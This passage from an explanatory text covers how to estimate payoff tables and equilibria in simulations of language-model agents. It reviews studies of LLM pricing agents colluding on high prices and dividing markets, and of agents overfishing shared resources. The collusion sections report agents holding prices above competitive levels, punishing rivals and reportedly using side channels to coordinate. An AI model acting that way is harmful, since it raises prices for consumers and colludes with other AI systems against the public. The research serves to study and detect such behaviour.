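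If the setting varies between episodes, as item values do in the bargaining game, it is usually better to draw a new setting for each episode than to repeat one. Suppose differences between settings contribute 6 to the variance of 9, and the model's random choice of words contributes the other 3. The average of 40 episodes has a variance of 9/40, or 0.23, if each episode has its own setting, but 6/10 + 3/40, or 0.68, if there are only ten settings with four episodes in each. *RestoreBench* made a similar choice when its budget ran short, covering more models and scenarios instead of repeating runs. But without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the scenario.

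### Guarantees for the equilibria of a sampled game

The calculations so far concern one comparison at a time, but an equilibrium depends on many entries in the payoff table. The more entries the table has, the more likely at least one is badly wrong. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) gives guarantees that cover all the entries at once.

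Suppose every estimated payoff is within ε of the true one. In a true equilibrium, no player gains by switching. But the estimated payoff for staying may be too low by ε and the one for switching too high by ε, so a player can appear to gain up to 2ε by switching. An analyst who keeps every profile with an apparent gain of at most 2ε will keep all the true equilibria. The analyst may also keep some profiles that are not equilibria, but the true gain from switching in any of them is at most 4ε, because the apparent gain can be too low by up to 2ε.

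Wellman and colleagues give the number of episodes per profile that makes every entry accurate to within ε with probability 1 − δ:

k ≥ c² ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

Here c is the range of possible payoffs and N is the number of entries in the table. For two players and six strategies, N is 36. If payoffs lie between 0 and 12, keeping the error to at most 1 with 95% probability takes 524 episodes per profile, which would cost about $16,500 in the worked budget. A table for five players has 756 entries, but because N appears inside a logarithm, the number of episodes per profile rises only to 743.

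With 40 episodes per profile, the formula gives an ε of 3.6 in the two-player game. This guarantees only that no player could gain more than 14.5 by switching strategies, which is uninformative when payoffs never differ by more than 12. The bound is loose because it uses only the payoff range and so has to assume the largest variance that range allows. Bounds that also use the actual variance can be much tighter. With a variance of 9, for example, Bernstein's inequality reduces the number of episodes required from 524 to about 190.

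Estimates from sampled payoffs are often much more accurate than the theoretical error bound guarantees. Wellman and colleagues simulated a small auction with two bidders and two strategies, 20 times per profile. The error bound was 5.63, although no true payoff in the table was above 5.68. Yet at the equilibrium of the sampled game, a bidder's regret, the most it could gain in the true game by switching strategies, was only 0.01. The bootstrap gave an average regret of 0.24 and a 95% limit of 0.72, which were too high but far more useful than the theoretical bound. A sampled game can also contain equilibria that the true game lacks. In 100 random auctions with three bidders, many false equilibria appeared at 100 samples per profile, and they steadily disappeared as the number of samples rose to 1,000.

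All these guarantees assume that the simulator is unbiased. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) defines the simulator as returning noisy payoffs that are correct on average. A language-model simulation can violate this assumption without any visible error, and running more episodes doesn't correct the problem. If long negotiations are more likely to hit a token limit and the analyst discards the unfinished episodes, the remaining ones overstate the payoff of agents that argue for a long time. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the average mixes two strategies.

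### Spending episodes where the equilibrium is uncertain

An analyst who only wants to confirm an equilibrium can skip most of the table. To check whether all five players using the same prompt is an equilibrium, the analyst needs that profile and the five profiles in which one player switches to another prompt. These six profiles cost $900, compared with $37,800 for all 252. Checking an equilibrium that mixes two prompts requires six profiles for the combinations of those two, plus 20 in which one player switches to one of the other four prompts.

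Which profiles are simulated matters more than how many. Of Lee's 11 markets, four have all firms using the same model, six have two firms using one model and two using another, and one has all four models. A full table would have 35 profiles. The missing ones include all 12 markets with three firms on one model and one on another, so we can't tell from the data whether a firm in an all-Claude market would gain by changing its model. Lee wasn't looking for equilibria in model choice. Testing even one of the single-model markets for stability would take three more profiles, or 48,000 more calls.

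Before confirming an equilibrium, the analyst must find a candidate. Wellman and colleagues describe one method, minimum-regret-first search. For each simulated profile, it records the largest gain found so far from one player switching strategy. It picks the profile where this gain is smallest, simulates one of its untested switches, updates the records and repeats. It usually finds a nearly stable profile after simulating only a small part of the payoff table. The method treats each simulated payoff as exact, so it works best when the noise is small compared with the differences between payoffs.

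Other methods also set how many episodes each profile gets. The analyst can start with a few episodes per profile, bootstrap the regret of the current candidate, and add episodes to the profiles that could overturn it. Wellman and colleagues report that rules based on bootstrap intervals did better than common rules of thumb. However, an analyst who checks repeatedly and stops as soon as the result looks clear may be misled by chance. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) derives a sampling schedule that keeps the guarantee valid when the algorithm stops.

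A targeted search can stop at the first equilibrium it confirms and miss a better one, as can the search for new strategies. Targeted search also saves less simulation on questions that need more of the payoff table, such as how an agent does against every possible opponent.

### Dropping strategies and profiles

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the other players do. No equilibrium gives it any probability, so the analyst can drop it. With five players, going from six strategies to five cuts the number of profiles from 252 to 126, and going to four leaves 56. The analyst saves the most simulation by dropping a dominated strategy early, when payoff estimates are rough and most likely to be wrong.

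Adding a strategy can also end dominance. Greedy dominates Restrained in the two-prompt fishing table, but some equilibria include Restrained once Conditional is added. An analyst who is still adding strategies should therefore retest the dropped ones before reporting a result.

Regret pruning drops single profiles instead of strategies. Every true equilibrium has an apparent gain of at most 2ε, so the analyst can stop simulating any profile in which switching appears to gain more than that. As the analyst runs more episodes, ε shrinks and the rule drops more profiles. With 40 episodes and an ε of 3.6, it would drop only profiles with an apparent gain above 7.2, and all the gains in the lake game are smaller than that. The rule therefore saves little simulation when the analyst runs few episodes, but it can save a lot when the analyst wants high accuracy.

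### Shared settings and corrections for luck

If one agent happens to draw generous outside options and another draws poor ones, their average payoffs will differ even if they negotiate equally well. The analyst can prevent this by using the same random seeds, and so the same settings, for both agents. The variance of the difference between their payoffs in one episode is then

Var(X − Y) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

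where ρ is the correlation between the two payoffs. In the earlier example, settings account for 6 of the variance of 9. If a good setting raises both agents' payoffs by the same amount, ρ is 2/3 and the variance of the difference falls from 18 to 6. Forty paired episodes are then as informative as 120 unpaired ones.

The method fails if the settings that favour one agent hurt the other, because the negative correlation makes the comparison noisier. It also doesn't remove the model's own randomness. Even if a vendor lets customers fix the seed for sampling words, two agents with different prompts will produce different texts, and the shared seed has little effect once the texts differ.

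Control variates correct for luck after the simulation. Suppose the items in a bargaining game are worth 10 on average, but those in the episodes simulated for one profile averaged 10.5. If each extra unit of value raises the agent's payoff by 0.5, the analyst subtracts 0.25 from the agent's average payoff. Wellman and colleagues describe the method's use in the supply-chain tournament, where one game took seven hours of processor time and payoffs depended heavily on the demand for computers. Adjusting for demand reduced the simulation needed by up to half. The analyst must know the true average of the quantity used for the correction, which is easy for item values but impossible for a quantity such as the politeness of an opponent's messages.

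### Estimating profiles without running them

Regression fits a formula to the simulated profiles and uses it to fill in the rest of the table. It assumes that payoffs change smoothly as players move from one strategy to another. In *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019) train a neural network on a tiny fraction of the profiles to predict what each strategy earns when everyone else uses a given mixture. They refine its predictions in several passes.

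A simpler regression did badly in Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*. It modeled payoffs as a linear function of the number of agents using each strategy, fitted to randomly sampled profiles. In one class of games, players could gain about ten times as much by deviating from the resulting equilibria as from those found with other methods. The true payoffs weren't linear, and the samples missed profiles an analyst needs, those in which nearly all agents play the same strategy. If 12 agents each choose among six strategies at random, all 12 make the same choice about once in 363 million draws.

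The fishing example shows how a smooth formula can fail. Suppose a restrained boat earns 10 when none of the other four boats is greedy, 9 when one is and 8 when two are. A straight line through these values gives 7 with three greedy boats and 6 with four. But if the stock collapses once three boats overfish, the boat's true earnings may be close to zero in both cases. An analyst who suspects such a threshold has to simulate profiles on both sides of it.

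### Cheaper models and shorter episodes

Replacing the assumed $2 model with GPT-5.6 Luna would cut the cost of the two-player table by almost 90%. But the model is part of the strategy, so the new table would describe agents built on Luna. Lee's four models set very different prices even though all came from the cheapest tier and had the same prompt and as little reasoning as each vendor allowed. A cheap model is therefore safest for finding bugs, estimating how much payoffs vary and selecting profiles to examine. The analyst can then run the intended model on the likely equilibrium and on every switch away from it by a single player. This can still miss an equilibrium that only the more expensive model would sustain. Converting agents into programs removes the model calls, but the programs may not behave like the agents.

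Population studies can also make fewer model calls by running a few representative agents. *APS* groups similar agents and simulates a prototype of each group. This assumes that members of a group respond alike, which is risky in a strategic game if a few unusual agents can start a price war or exhaust a resource.

Using fewer rounds or fewer possible actions also lowers the cost, but it changes the game. Lee ran a pilot of 300 rounds and found that the results for rounds 151 to 200 were almost the same as for rounds 251 to 300. Ending at 200 saved a third of the calls. The pilot covered only markets in which all firms used the same model, so it is weaker evidence for mixed markets. Lee decided against ending each run once prices seemed stable, because some runs changed course late and this rule would have cut off more of these changes for some models than for others.

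### Representing many players by a few

Player reduction approximates a game with many players by using a smaller one. With 25 boats and six prompts, the full table has C(30, 25) = 142,506 profiles. The oldest method, hierarchical reduction, divides the boats into five groups of five and has each group switch prompts together, which leaves 252 profiles. This can misidentify equilibria, because an equilibrium depends on what one boat gains by switching alone. Suppose the fish stock survives four greedy boats but not five. When a whole group turns greedy, the stock collapses and the group loses, so universal restraint looks stable. But a single boat would gain by turning greedy, because the stock would survive.

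Deviation-preserving reduction, which Wiedenbeck and Wellman introduced, avoids this error. Each of the five players in the reduced game controls one boat and treats each of the other four as a block of six boats, for a total of 25. Suppose two players choose prompt A, one chooses B and two choose C. To find the payoff of A, the analyst simulates seven boats with A (the player's own boat and one block of six), six with B and 12 with C. The payoff of B comes from a different episode, with 12 boats using A, one using B and 12 using C.

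The other four players can form C(9, 4) = 126 combinations of prompts. The analyst pairs each combination with each of the six prompts for the remaining boat, which gives 6 × 126 = 756 profiles instead of 142,506. In general, reducing a game to n players with m strategies takes m × C(n + m − 2, n − 1) profiles.

Each of those episodes still has 25 agents. At 40 episodes, 50 rounds and 1.5 cents per call, a profile costs $750, so the 756 profiles in the reduced table would cost $567,000 and the full table about $107 million. At GPT-5.6 Luna's prices, the reduced table would cost about $60,000. Player reduction makes such a study conceivable, but the study also needs cheap calls or fewer episodes.

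A profile in which everyone uses the same strategy is an equilibrium of the reduced game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game. For mixtures, the method assumes that payoffs change smoothly with the number of players using each strategy, and its error can be arbitrarily large. In the example with 25 boats, the other boats switch strategies in blocks of six, so the reduced table has no entries between zero and six greedy rivals, where the threshold of five lies.

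Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested the method on games with 12 players and six strategies, which are small enough to solve in full. In congestion games, where a facility is worth less the more players use it, they compared the set of strategies used in equilibrium in the reduced and full games. With four players in the reduced game, the sets differed by 0.10 strategies on average under the method and 1.05 under hierarchical reduction. In a game about extending credit, the differences were 1.60 and 3.72. With six players in the reduced credit game, hierarchical reduction was slightly more accurate, with a difference of 1.19 against 1.39 for the method. Reducing the credit game to two players also eliminated many strategies as dominated, although none of them was dominated in the full game.

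An analyst can test a mixed equilibrium from a reduced game without building the full table. For each of the six prompts, one boat uses that prompt while the other 24 draw theirs at random from the equilibrium mixture, with a new draw in every episode. If some prompt clearly earns more than those in the mixture, the mixture is not an equilibrium of the full game. With 40 episodes per prompt, the test takes 240 episodes and costs $4,500.

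## Collusion among pricing agents

In early simulations of collusion among language-model agents, researchers gave every firm an agent, ran the market and compared the prices with those expected under competition. These experiments show how particular agents behave once deployed, but a firm seeking the highest profit might have chosen a different agent. In 2026, Luo and colleagues built a payoff table, which the early simulations lacked, to find out which agents firms would choose.

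### The pricing game

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for competing firms in each of 300 periods. They revised the paper in August 2026 and included tests of a newer model. The market comes from earlier research on simpler learning programs. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

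q₁ = 100 · e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1) · q₁. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. In the equilibrium of a single period, both firms charge 1.47, which is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The formula gives these profits for the two prices and the midpoint between them:

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.70 | Rival charges 1.92 |
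|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that charges 1.47 earns | 22.3 | 31.0 | 36.8 |
| A firm that charges 1.70 earns | 18.5 | 30.4 | 41.0 |
| A firm that charges 1.92 earns | 11.8 | 22.0 | 33.7 |

The firms face the same kind of social dilemma as in the fishing game. The collusion index, which Luo and colleagues take from the earlier research, places the average profit on a scale between the two benchmarks:

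collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0% when the firms earn 22.3 each and 100% when they earn 33.7 each. If both charge the midpoint price of 1.70, the index is already 71%, because the first increases above the competitive price add the most profit.

### Prices under two prompts

The agents in the main experiment used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Of the five models Fish and colleagues tried, it was the only one that reliably found the best price when it was the sole seller. Before each decision, an agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of market history, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It did not receive the demand formula or any information about who or what set the rival's price. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

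Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned cooperation. One, which I will call the profit prompt, added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability.

In the other, the undercutting prompt, Fish and colleagues added that pricing below the competitor typically increases sales, and they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments. They ran 21 markets with each prompt, always giving both firms the same one.

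With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, which is 55% on the collusion index. With the profit prompt, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The difference in profits is statistically weaker than the difference in prices, partly because charging above the monopoly price reduces profit.

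The prompts differ in several phrases, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether pricing below the competitor usually sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. This rules out the simple explanation that only the undercutting prompt conveyed how demand works.

Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random and when one firm had a better product. Fish and colleagues then tried to lower prices by adding to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, an impatient firm has more reason to undercut, because it cares less about a later price war. In 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the addition. The agents' plans were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. A firm that wants its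 agent to compete therefore has to test each instruction, because it can't assume the agent will respond as economic theory predicts a rational one would.

The result also holds for a newer model, but it is weaker. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues gave the profit prompt to GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79. The average profit was 27.2, or 43% on the index, and the median profit was 29.2, or 60%. Two firms that both charged 1.79 in every period would have earned 32.5 each, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, between firms or over time.

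### Concern about price wars

In the table above, a firm that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.70 gains 7.3 in the first period. If the rival then permanently charges 1.47, the firm can earn at most 22.3 in each later period, about 11 less than before the cut. An agent that expects this response has a reason to keep its price high.

Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences to see whether the agents reasoned in this way. Only 239 sentences mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. So few mentions are weak evidence by themselves, and a model's stated reason may not be what drives its choice.

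Fish and colleagues tested whether an agent's plans affect its next price. They reset a finished run to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence that advised against a price war, and erased its insights. Across 3,024 cases, the agent's price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. Erasing the insights could also have affected the price. But the price fell by 0.038 when they did the same with sentences that recommended undercutting, so the content of the plan matters. The gap between the two treatments is 0.077, about a sixth of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

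They also estimated how an agent's price depends on both firms' prices in the previous period:

price now = constant + γ · own last price + δ · rival's last price

With the profit prompt, γ was 0.484 and δ was 0.103. With the undercutting prompt, they were 0.280 and 0.022. Fish and colleagues interpret the positive values of δ as a scheme of reward and punishment that is stronger and lasts longer under the profit prompt.

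The measured punishment is mild, however. If a rival lowers its price by 0.22 and keeps it there, an agent with the profit prompt lowers its own by about 0.02 in the next period and eventually by 20% of the rival's cut (0.103/(1 − 0.484)). By this estimate, a firm that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.70 would earn about 39 per period, up from 33.7. Agents may react more strongly to a deep cut than to the ordinary price movements in the data, which a linear formula would miss. They may also have refrained from undercutting because they expected a punishment that would not have come.

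### Auctions and divided markets

Fish and colleagues found that prompt wording had a similar effect in auctions, where bidders collude by bidding low. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued at v. The highest bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition should have driven both bids up to v. Over 12 runs with each prompt, each agent earned an average of 0.115v when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.006v when it stressed that higher bids improve the chance of winning.

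Firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, simulated two firms that each choose how much of two goods to produce (Cournot competition). The price of each good is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity of that good the two firms supply. In the main setting, each firm makes one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are reversed.

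In the one-round equilibrium, each firm produces 46.7 units of the good that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other, and earns 1,444. If each firm makes only its lower-cost good and supplies 60 units, as a monopolist would, it earns 1,800. A firm that cheated on this division by selling 20 units in its rival's market would gain 200 in that round and cost the rival 600.

In a representative run, two agents based on GPT-4.1 divided the markets completely, and neither returned to a market it had left. Consumer surplus, the value customers receive beyond what they pay, was 73% of its competitive level, compared with 67% under a full monopoly.

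Some specialisation is efficient when each firm is better at making one good, so a divided market does not prove collusion. Stronger evidence comes from a run in which the costs were 49 and 50. Competing firms would have split each market almost equally, but the agents again divided the markets between themselves. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested divided the markets, but only a few restricted output enough to harm consumers. The researchers suggest that the agents stayed out of each other's markets because they foresaw retaliation. This explanation is untested, because the researchers did not force an agent to re-enter and observe the response.

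### Letting firms choose their agents

In these main experiments, both firms used the same agent. Fish and colleagues also ran markets in which one firm used the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt. The undercutting agent charged less and earned more than its rival.

Fish and colleagues compare the two firms within one market, not the two prompts against the same rival, so their result does not show that a firm should switch to the undercutting prompt. In the lake example, Greedy earns more than Conditional when the two meet, but a company facing Conditional earns more by choosing Conditional than by choosing Greedy.

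Luo and colleagues make the comparison that an equilibrium requires. Their market has the same demand formula and costs, with quantities divided by 100, so the competitive profit is 0.22 and the monopoly profit is 0.34. A firm chooses an instruction and a starting history for its agent before play:

| Label | Instruction or history |
|---|---|
| p0 | No added instruction |
| p1 | The rival may learn to respond optimally, so choose a strategy that is profitable even then |
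| p2 | Try to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it |
| h0 | No history |
| h1 | Play against a copy of the same model |
| h2 | Play against a trained pricing program that colludes and resists exploitation |
| h3 | Play against tit-for-tat, which answers the rival's last move in kind |

The histories come from practice games in which the prompt also described the opponent. Each practice game ended once prices had stayed the same for ten rounds. Luo and colleagues kept the price record and removed the agent's plans and insights before the real game began.

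There were 24 combinations of model, instruction and history. Those based on GPT-5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price, so the payoff table covers six agents based on the larger GPT-5-mini. Each pair played 40 games of 50 rounds from randomly chosen starting prices. To limit the number of model calls, Luo and colleagues allowed only four prices: the three in the earlier table and one below the competitive price.

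### The collusive equilibria

The appendix to Luo and colleagues gives the average payoff of each agent against every other:

| Agent | vs p2h3 | vs p0h2 | vs p1h2 | vs p2h1 | vs p1h1 | vs p0h0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p2h3 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| p0h2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| p1h2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| p2h1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
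| p1h1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| p0h0 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Luo and colleagues report two pure-strategy equilibria, involving p2h3 and p0h2, and a mixed equilibrium in which a firm chooses p2h3 with probability 0.44 and p0h2 with probability 0.56. Against this mixture, a firm that chose one of the other four agents would lose 0.047 to 0.059 per round, or 40% to 50% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. Firms that expect their rivals to deploy colluding agents therefore have a strong reason to do the same.

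On the rounded averages, p0h2 and p2h3 are each the best response to the other and not to themselves. For example, a firm facing p2h3 earns 0.31 with p0h2 and 0.29 with p2h3. The pure-strategy equilibria would then have one firm using p0h2 and the other using p2h3. But the differences in earnings are only 0.01 to 0.02, and the 95% margins on the two agents' regrets are 0.008 and 0.009, so the data aren't precise enough to show which combination is stable.

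Luo and colleagues describe the payoffs as close to those of perfect collusion. On the index, a payoff of 0.29 is about 58%, 0.31 is about 75%, and the mixed equilibrium is roughly two thirds. Two firms that always charged the middle price of 1.70 would earn 0.304 each, so the averages are consistent with agents settling on that price. They are also consistent with most runs reaching the monopoly price and the rest ending in competition.

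The small number of prices makes the middle price easier to sustain. If both firms charge 1.70, a firm can profitably undercut only by dropping to 1.47, which raises its profit by 0.006. A firm free to choose any price could gain 0.017 by charging 1.57, so an agent with finer control over its price would have a stronger incentive to undercut.

Competition may also be nearly stable. When both firms use p0h0, the agent with no history or added instruction, each earns 0.23. To two decimals, none of the other five agents earns more than that against p0h0, so neither firm would gain noticeably by switching alone. Luo and colleagues do not list this profile as an equilibrium. The lake game was similar, with Conditional and Greedy both stable. The rule of reporting the equilibrium with the highest entropy would select the collusive mixture even if competition were also an exact equilibrium.

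Collusion depended on the combination of instruction and history. Two firms with p0h2 earned 0.30 each. When both added the p1 instruction to prepare for a rival that responds optimally, they earned 0.24. With the p2 instruction, firms earned 0.29 if given the tit-for-tat history but only 0.23 if given a history of play against the same model.

### Recovery after a price war

In experiments by Luo and colleagues, most of the agents behaved like a grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the rival defects and then never cooperates again. Once cooperation broke down, the agents usually settled at competitive prices. The exception was p2h3. Against p0h2 and p1h1, it kept trying high prices after long periods of competition and gradually brought the rival back to cooperation.

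This kind of patience can leave an agent with less than its rival. Against p1h1, p2h3 earned 0.23 while p1h1 earned 0.25, so p1h1 gained more from the recovery attempts. The less forgiving p0h2 earned about the same against p1h1, at 0.22. Against p0h2, however, p2h3 earned 0.31, the highest payoff in the table. Its persistence was valuable mainly when the rival would also cooperate.

Luo and colleagues infer that the agent used older history, including the practice games, although models tend to give recent rounds more weight. A memory-one description of the agent would leave out the effect of that older history.

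### Unequal costs

Luo and colleagues applied the same method to Q-learning, an older technique that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates those estimates with experience. They trained 1,000 pricing policies, grouped them by how well they colluded and resisted exploitation, and let firms choose a group and a learning speed. Each market had 15 price levels and lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

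When both firms had a unit cost of 1, the equilibrium in fixed choices reached about 70% on the collusion index and the mixed equilibrium reached about 50%. When one firm's cost was 0.8, Luo and colleagues concluded that collusion did not persist. The low-cost firm chose policies from the least collusive group because it could profit from competing. The high-cost firm mostly chose policies that were hard to exploit.

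Profits did not fall all the way to the competitive level, so it is safer to describe collusion as weakened than as removed. Based on the payoffs in the appendix to Luo and colleagues' paper, the high-cost firm earned about 0.19 in equilibrium, compared with 0.17 under competition, and the low-cost firm earned 0.36, compared with 0.31. These figures give an index of about 27%. The matching table for equal costs gives 50% for the equilibrium in fixed choices. This is lower than the 70% above, which comes from a running average of profits over 100 rounds.

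Letting firms choose their own learning settings still has a considerable effect. Luo and colleagues point to an earlier study in which Q-learning firms with even more unequal costs reached 76%, but the researchers in that study gave both firms the same settings. A low-cost firm that can choose its own settings has less reason to accept a collusive arrangement.

Luo and colleagues report the language-model game only with equal costs, so it is unknown whether unequal costs would weaken collusion there too. The other experiments do not answer this question either. Fish and colleagues varied product quality, but they gave both firms the same prompt and did not let them choose another. In the markets of Lin and colleagues, each firm had an advantage in one good, so neither was stronger overall.

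Luo and colleagues also tested a third technique, UCB, which favours prices it has tried less often. Its agents colluded more than the Q-learners. But when they added a Q-learner with random starting values to the UCB table, this Q-learner entered the equilibrium with a probability of 0.48, although most other Q-learners could exploit it. The language-model table includes no strategy of a different kind, but a simple program that undercuts in every round would be easy to add.

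### Why the agent without a history competed

The p0h0 agent is the most similar to the agents of Fish and colleagues because it has a similar prompt and starts without a history. However, it charged the competitive price unless the game started at collusive prices. It earned 0.23 against itself, which is less than 10% on the index.

Luo and colleagues could not rerun the original experiment because the vendor had withdrawn the model, so they used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and several Gemini models instead. Because the models differed, their conflicting results are not, strictly speaking, a failed replication.

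At least one newer model, GPT-5.2, still priced well above the competitive level in February 2026. Fish and colleagues cite their own later work, which found the same tendency to varying degrees in Claude and Gemini models. GPT-5-mini may just behave differently from these models.

The experiments differ in other ways that could matter. Fish and colleagues' agents could set any price and had 300 periods, while Luo and colleagues' agents chose among four prices over 50 rounds. Luo and colleagues' prompt also contains the demand formula, which a capable model can use to work out the best reply to its rival's current price. An agent that has to learn demand by experiment may never find that price. But the prompt also includes a warning against constant undercutting because of price wars, which should have encouraged collusion.

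Running GPT-5-mini in Fish and colleagues' market with and without the demand formula would separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. Until someone does this, the finding that plain language-model agents collude is established only for particular combinations of model and prompt.

### High prices, punishment and agreement

Researchers use "collusion" for several things that need different evidence. Fish and colleagues define it broadly, counting any case where learning programs produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to. Their price data meet this definition, but high prices can also come from an agent that searches badly or largely ignores its rival. Some agents with the profit prompt charged more than a monopolist would, which a successful cartel would avoid.

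A narrower definition of collusion requires that the firms keep prices high by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. To test for this, an analyst can force one agent to cut its price, let the market continue, and measure how the rival responds and whether the cut was profitable. The resets that Fish and colleagues developed would make such a test easy, but they used them to study an agent's own next price. In their regression, agents respond to rivals, but perhaps too weakly to deter undercutting. Luo and colleagues come closer to this test for language-model agents, because they calculate the best response to each recovered policy. The p0h2 agent scored well on that calculation, within the limits of 16 queries per situation and a memory of one round.

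A punishment also has to be credible, meaning that carrying it out is in the punisher's own interest when the time comes. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats among their pairs of trained policies, and they suggest that realistic collusion may not depend on such threats.

The agents in these experiments could not exchange messages, and their prices alone don't show that they agreed to anything. Fish and colleagues quote Timo Klein's 2020 warning that collusion learned by the programs themselves may be very hard to prosecute, since the firms may not know what strategy their program has learned. They also mention a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

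People can also reach an agreement before the agents play, by coordinating which agents to deploy. A law firm cited by Fish and colleagues warns businesses against adopting pricing software on the understanding that competitors also use it and that it will help stabilise prices. In an equilibrium such as the one between p2h3 and p0h2, each firm has reason to keep its agent without a promise from the other. But a firm has to give its agent a cooperative history in advance, and if competition is also stable, something has to lead both firms to do so.

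Q-learning policies that had trained together reached more than 80% on the collusion index with little or no further adaptation, while policies from separate training runs needed time to adjust to each other. Luo and colleagues suggest that investigators could use this difference to check prices for signs of coordination that took place before deployment.

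## Collapse of cooperation over shared resources and public goods

Although restraint among sellers costs their customers money, it preserves a shared resource such as the fish in a lake. Since 2024, researchers have run many simulations in which language-model agents share a resource or pay into a common fund, and the agents often exhaust the resource or stop paying. This can happen for two reasons. An agent may misjudge how its catch will affect next month's stock, in which case better forecasting would increase its earnings. Or taking more may be in its owner's interest, in which case better forecasting won't help, and a more capable agent may even be quicker to overfish.

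The early simulations fixed the agents, as the early pricing experiments did. Later ones let users switch to agents that earn more.

### Five agents on one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model manage a resource for 12 months. In the fishery version, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month, each agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulator then makes the catches public, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, nobody can fish again. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each.

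Two other versions have the same arithmetic but involve sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Piatti and colleagues ran each version five times per model. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months:

| Model | Survival rate | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
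| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Eight others in the main comparison | 0% | 1.8 or less |

Vendors have since replaced these models, so the rates are of historical interest. The experiments on what caused the collapses remain more relevant. When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four models with survival rates above 10%, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In most of the conversations they analysed, the agents had agreed on catches at or below the sustainable limit.

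Piatti and colleagues also tried universalisation, a form of moral reasoning based on the question "what if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. Average survival rose by four months. But the sentence includes the sustainable limit, which agents would otherwise have to calculate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the moral question from the effect of the number. A cleaner test would give some agents only the limit and others only the question.

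Further evidence suggests that arithmetic was the main problem. The researchers gave each model 150 short problems on each of four skills, including choosing a sustainable catch without group interaction. Differences in this skill accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models, and even the best model chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time.

### The 2025 reproduction

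Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery version with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived all 12 months in every run, as did DeepSeek-V3, which the original study had not tested. The smaller models ruined the lake within two months. The reproduction confirms which models succeed, but it does not confirm the survival rates in the table above because those also cover the pasture and the river, where models did worse.

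The universalisation sentence again had a large effect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini went from one month to 12, and Llama-3-8B went from two to 12.

Curvo and colleagues then replaced the lake with a shared house in which five flatmates must remove rubbish before it makes the house unlivable. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent. GPT-4o-mini lasted one month on the lake and all 12 months in the house, and most other models that had failed at fishing also succeeded in the house. If the versions are equivalent, incentives can't explain the difference. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns with the rubbish, which they never did with the fish, perhaps because chore rotas are common in the text that models learn from.

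Telling agents how they feel about one another also affects the outcome. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements about liking, trust or influence to the prompts of GovSim agents. In groups of three, entirely positive statements led to clearly better outcomes than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. In groups of five, whether positive statements led to better outcomes than no statements depended on the model and on which pairs of agents the statements covered.

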